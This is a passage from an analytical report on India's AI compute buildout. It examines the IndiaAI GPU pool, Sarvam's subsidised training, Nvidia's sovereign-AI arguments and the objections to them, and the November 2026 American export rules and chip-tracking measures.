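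The 10,000 new GPUs planned for the round would supply 438 million GPU-hours over five years, 47 times what the government had sanctioned for the 237 projects. Those hours would cost about ₹5,100 crore at the first round's average price. At the B200's on-demand price, they would cost more than ₹14,000 crore, which exceeds the whole mission's budget. The government would recover some of this from users and should get a bulk discount, but it would need either much lower bids or more money to fill the round with Nvidia's newer chips.

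Yotta offered 17,000 B300s, more than the government plans to take from all bidders combined. It said the GPUs would serve customers abroad too. Nvidia's own cloud service is due to use about half of Yotta's 20,736 B300s, so Yotta could not also supply 17,000 from that cluster.

### Sarvam

Sarvam, founded in Bengaluru in 2023, is the best-documented user of the programme. In April 2025, MeitY selected it to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its allocation of 4,096 H100s at Yotta was the largest IndiaAI had made. Yotta delivered the chips in stages, starting with about 1,600, and later said that Sarvam was using all of them.

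Outlook Business gives the cost of the computing as ₹246.71 crore. At E2E's six-month price of ₹139 per GPU-hour, running 4,096 GPUs for 180 days would cost ₹246 crore. The close match suggests that the L1 system worked as designed in this case and Yotta rented out its GPUs at E2E's price.

By August 2026 Sarvam had released two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The 105-billion-parameter model is somewhat smaller than the one MeitY had announced, though parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. Sarvam now says it is building a model with more than a trillion parameters.

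It is less clear how much of the bill the state paid. Outlook Business reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, exactly 40% of the bill, but also says that companies building foundation models get 100%. One clue is that the government received debentures in return for its support. These must convert into shares, and the government expected them to become 1–2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*.

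Nvidia's investment in August provides a check on that range. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B* that Nvidia paid about ₹238 crore, or $25 million, for 1.66% of Sarvam. At the same price, ₹98.68 crore would buy only 0.7%, while the full ₹246.71 crore would buy 1.7%. Either the state covered more than 40% of the bill or its debentures convert at a discount.

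Nvidia was the largest investor in that round, and Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar confirmed that it was Nvidia's first investment in an Indian company. Nvidia often buys shares in its customers. Business Standard reports that Huang defended the practice in November 2025 by saying "we get a share of their company". Sarvam plans to spend part of the new money on computing, and Nvidia's ₹238 crore would pay for nearly six more months of the same 4,096 H100s.

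## What Nvidia's leaders say about sovereign AI in India, and the objections

Nvidia's leaders publicly defend these purchases on the grounds of sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build and run AI with its own infrastructure, data, people and companies. Dhupar, Huang and Puri emphasize different parts of this idea and do not specify how much has to be Indian.

### What Dhupar wants India to own

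D'Cruze (2025), in *AI sovereignty essential for India*, asked Dhupar whether India could take part in AI without a large language model of its own. Dhupar replied that India needed both specialised models and a "foundational" model, a general one that others can adapt. He expected Indian companies to build services on these models for the whole population, as they had with UPI, the country's instant-payment system.

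He also credited Huang with an early role in Indian AI policy. He said that Modi invited Huang to discuss AI in 2018, which led to the government's "AI for All" strategy paper, and that the need for AI sovereignty was stressed in talks between the two men in 2023.

Speaking with Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, in January 2026, he instead emphasized that models have limited value until people apply them to something, Storyboard18 reported. He saw India's opportunity in low-cost, widespread use, while the rest of the world was preoccupied with model size and computing power. The two positions are compatible if India's own model doesn't have to match the best in the world, but they require different spending. Training a foundation model takes one large cluster for some months, whereas a service with millions of users needs dependable machines every day.

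In his October 2024 blog post, Dhupar counted it as progress that Indian companies were filling "AI factories", large data centres for producing AI, with Nvidia's GPUs. He did not tell D'Cruze that India must make its own chips. He therefore seems to think that the models and services should be Indian but the hardware can come from abroad.

On what holds India back, he told D'Cruze that schools should teach critical thinking instead of rote learning, and that many companies were still running trials. Outlook Business' *India Can Leapfrog To Accelerated Computing As It Has No Legacy* reports his view that India's late start isn't a handicap, because the country has no older infrastructure to replace and can go straight to GPU data centres. Asked about American tariffs and geopolitical tensions in Outlook Business' *India Can Export Digital Experiences to the World*, he declined to comment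 on how they affected Nvidia.

### Huang and Puri

In Mumbai in October 2024, Huang made the best-known case for sovereign AI in India. According to Nvidia, he said, "It makes complete sense that India should manufacture its own AI," and added, "You should not export data to import intelligence."

At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, Huang urged India to hurry. INDIA New England News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Urges India to Move Faster on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every country has to move faster" and that he was anxious to see Indian start-ups build a local AI economy. He also said the United States wanted to lead in every layer of the technology, while other countries should be able to choose the components they need. Choosing components is a looser idea than manufacturing one's own AI, and it leaves plenty of room for Nvidia as a supplier.

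In his 2026 post, Puri uses the term "sovereign AI" loosely. He calls BharatGen, a government-backed project, a "sovereign AI initiative" and reports that it built a 17-billion-parameter model from scratch with Nvidia's NeMo software. He also promotes, as material for sovereign AI, an Nvidia dataset of 21 million invented Indian personas based on census data. BharatGen's models are open source and Nvidia's dataset is also open. This kind of reliance on Nvidia is therefore fairly mild, since nobody can take back a model that others have already downloaded.

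### Testing the argument

Across their statements, Nvidia's leaders argue that a nation's data has value, and that a nation that sends it abroad has to buy back the AI that foreigners make from it. They conclude that India needs computing at home and should build large GPU data centres now.

The claim about data is sound for some kinds, such as hospital records and recordings of less common languages. A company building for Indian users needs these, and they are hard for outsiders to get. But foreign developers can collect a good deal of Indian text from the public web, whether or not Reliance builds anything at Jamnagar.

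What Huang calls exporting data differs from exporting ore or cotton because the country still has the data afterward. India could let a foreign company train on a dataset and then train its own model on the same data, though it would lose exclusivity, which may be worth a lot.

India also doesn't always have to pay for the finished product, because developers in several countries release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, reports that Sarvam has announced a service that runs such models, some of them Chinese. If a company that the state chose to build an Indian model sees a business in serving foreign ones, some imported intelligence must be a good deal.

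Those models still have to run somewhere, and there are better reasons to run them in India than the one Huang gave. A hospital may want its records to stay under Indian law, and a bank may not want to rely on a service that a foreign company could withdraw. Forrester's *India’s AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test* adds a practical reason: most Indian companies have lacked reliable access to power, cooling and GPUs, so they could not turn their AI trials into working systems.

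A data centre in India doesn't necessarily serve India, though. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) counts more than $300 billion in data-centre commitments over the previous year and attributes part of the boom to a 20-year tax holiday and state concessions. Because Indian demand is weak, Rhodium expects global cloud companies to be the main users. L&T's 10,000 GPUs for Together AI fit this pattern.

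The last step in the argument, that India should build big and build now, is the weakest. Nvidia plans a new platform every year, so a buyer who waits gets more computing for the money, and most of the GPUs that companies had committed to the state pool were idle or not yet installed in the spring of 2026. Dhupar's point about leapfrogging also favors waiting, because if having no old equipment is an advantage, India loses it by buying. There is still a case for hurrying, since engineers learn by using the machines and late buyers wait longer when chips are scarce.

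The need for domestic computing doesn't determine whose chips to buy, or how many. Sarvam was allocated 4,096 H100s for training, and that need alone doesn't explain why Yotta should order 95,000 newer GPUs.

### Four kinds of control

Some of the confusion comes from the word "sovereign", which can refer to where the data sits, who runs the machines, who owns the models, or who can cut off chips and technical support. The Indian projects differ on these points:

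| Project | Data | Who runs the machines | Who owns the models | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta's B300 cluster | In India | Yotta, with Nvidia's cloud service on about half | Yotta's and Nvidia's customers | Nvidia |
| Reliance at Jamnagar | In India | Reliance | No model from the Nvidia partnership announced | Nvidia |
| L&T's GPUs in Chennai | In India | L&T, for the American company Together AI | Together AI's customers | Nvidia |
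| Sarvam's training on the state pool | In India | Yotta | Sarvam | Nvidia |

All four projects keep the data in India, but this protects it less when an American company provides the service, because American courts can order the company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. That could matter to customers of Together AI or Nvidia's DGX Cloud, but much less to someone who rents directly from Yotta.

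Sarvam comes closest to what Dhupar described, an Indian company that owns a model it trained in India. Nvidia's 1.66% stake is too small to change that. None of the projects gives India control over the supply of chips.

### Advice from a seller

Nvidia profits when India follows its advice, and both Dhupar and Puri work in sales. Huang addressed his call for speed to "every country", and advice that a seller gives to all its customers is weak evidence of what any one of them needs.

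Nvidia may be right that India needs more computing, even though it profits from selling it. The Indian government, which earns nothing from Nvidia's sales, reached the same conclusion. Its agreement would be stronger evidence if it had done so independently, but Dhupar himself says Huang was talking to Modi about AI six years before the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission.

Nvidia's commercial interest matters most for claims about how much to buy and how soon, and for sales figures that are hard to check. According to IMA India, Dhupar argued that Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would have increased computing power about a hundredfold over the last decade, while accelerated computing increased it about a millionfold. A buyer relying on that comparison would want to know how much of the gain came from better chips, how much from using more of them,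 and how much from calculating with less precise numbers.

### Using AI or owning the hardware

Another objection is that India would gain more from using AI widely than from owning the machines. Hindustan Times' *Lessons for India from the Nvidia saga, and the AI race* (2026) argues that India should focus on spreading AI to raise productivity and improve public services. Its model is UPI, where the state provided a shared foundation and private companies built competing services on it.

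Dhupar's January 2026 remarks and his praise of UPI are close to this view. The usual reply, which Forrester makes, is that Indian companies could not use AI widely because they lacked reliable computing. This was probably true for some, and founders were still complaining of long waits for GPUs in late 2026. But the low use of the state pool suggests that more hardware is not enough. Short leases, slow approvals and a shortage of finished products can limit use just as much, and the large GPU orders don't fix any of these problems.

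### One foreign supplier

Domestic data centres are supposed to solve India's reliance on foreign cloud companies, but critics say India is replacing it with reliance on Nvidia. After Huang resigned in November 2026, Business Today's *India's AI infrastructure bet* (2026) asked how exposed the country's GPU-rental companies were and whether Indian firms could build alternatives.

India's semiconductor projects are not yet a substitute for Nvidia. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) complains that most of the government's recent AI papers treat computing as something to buy, never to build. He contrasts the IndiaAI Mission with the separate India Semiconductor Mission, which has brought in a Micron assembly and test plant in Gujarat, a Tata packaging plant in Assam and a planned Tata chip factory at Dholera. These are real achievements, but the most advanced process planned for Dholera is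 28 nanometres, several generations behind the one used for Nvidia's H100.

Without an Indian chip that matches Nvidia's, refusing to buy from Nvidia would mean buying from another foreign company or having less computing power. Owning the machines gives some protection, because a GPU in Yotta's building keeps working if Nvidia stops selling to India, whereas a foreign cloud company can close an account overnight. This protection declines as the machines age, and Gorilla, which is financing much of Yotta's hardware, depreciates it over five years.

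The state pool offers a little more protection, since 18% of the units on offer come from Google, AMD, Amazon and Intel. These could help if Nvidia raised its prices or fell behind on deliveries, but all four companies are American, so their units would not help if the US government restricted exports.

### American export rules

Washington came close to limiting India's access to advanced chips in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips. India was in the middle tier, where each country would have been limited to roughly 50,000 H100-class GPUs through 2027, with exceptions for specially approved data centres. Yotta's planned order alone is for nearly twice that many GPUs, and they are much faster.

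The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. India isn't on that list.

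Another part of the new rule applies everywhere, including India. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says this part is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The chips now need a licence if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

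The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it 15,832 points. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, less than a tenth of Yotta's. Computing power at several sites is added together if the owner has linked the sites to work as one.

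The rule also limits the control that comes with owning GPUs. It covers later transfers and changes of use, so an Indian company that bought its GPUs legally may still need an American licence before transferring them or using them to serve a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

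This removes one possible use for India's idle GPUs. In October 2026, when Indian officials were planning to encourage providers to sell spare capacity abroad, Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to be keen to rent it for as long as American rules allowed. Three weeks later, the rules no longer allowed most such rentals. But the Hindi news site Patrika News (2026) suggests that the curbs on South-East Asia could send data-centre business to India, where Reliance, Adani and Tata are all building. This forecast is plausible, since customers could avoid the licensing delays they face in Malaysia by going to India.

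### What happened in November 2026

Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. Ruchica S found that the company's announcement of his departure gave no new schedule for its Indian projects. Yotta's B300 cluster was already late by then, and no Indian buyer is known to have lost an order or had one delayed because of the change. The 11 days under an interim chief executive show that the orders did not depend on Huang being in the job from day to day, but they are little guide to what would happen if Nvidia or the American government withheld chips.

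Nvidia's tighter checks on its customers may last longer. Before Huang left, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). By late November, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were warning cloud providers not to rent to Chinese companies at all (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*). Yotta has set aside nearly all of its B300 cluster for Nvidia and the IndiaAI Mission, so it should lose little business there from either demand.

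On November 30 Nvidia announced that "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for American audits. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the tool as free and open source, and says it can locate GPUs, monitor their health and detect tampering. None of these functions would switch a GPU off, but an Indian provider that runs its own machines in its own building will have to let an American supplier and American officials verify where they are.

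Martin also quotes a server seller with customers in Malaysia who worries that the new American rules will delay honest buyers. Indian companies don't face the same licence requirement, so his experience may not apply to them.

In the same announcement, Nvidia said it supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. It did not list the allies, and India has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. If Nvidia does not count India as an ally, Indian buyers may have to wait longer whenever chips are scarce. Yotta would be affected most, because it hopes to receive a large order in 2027.
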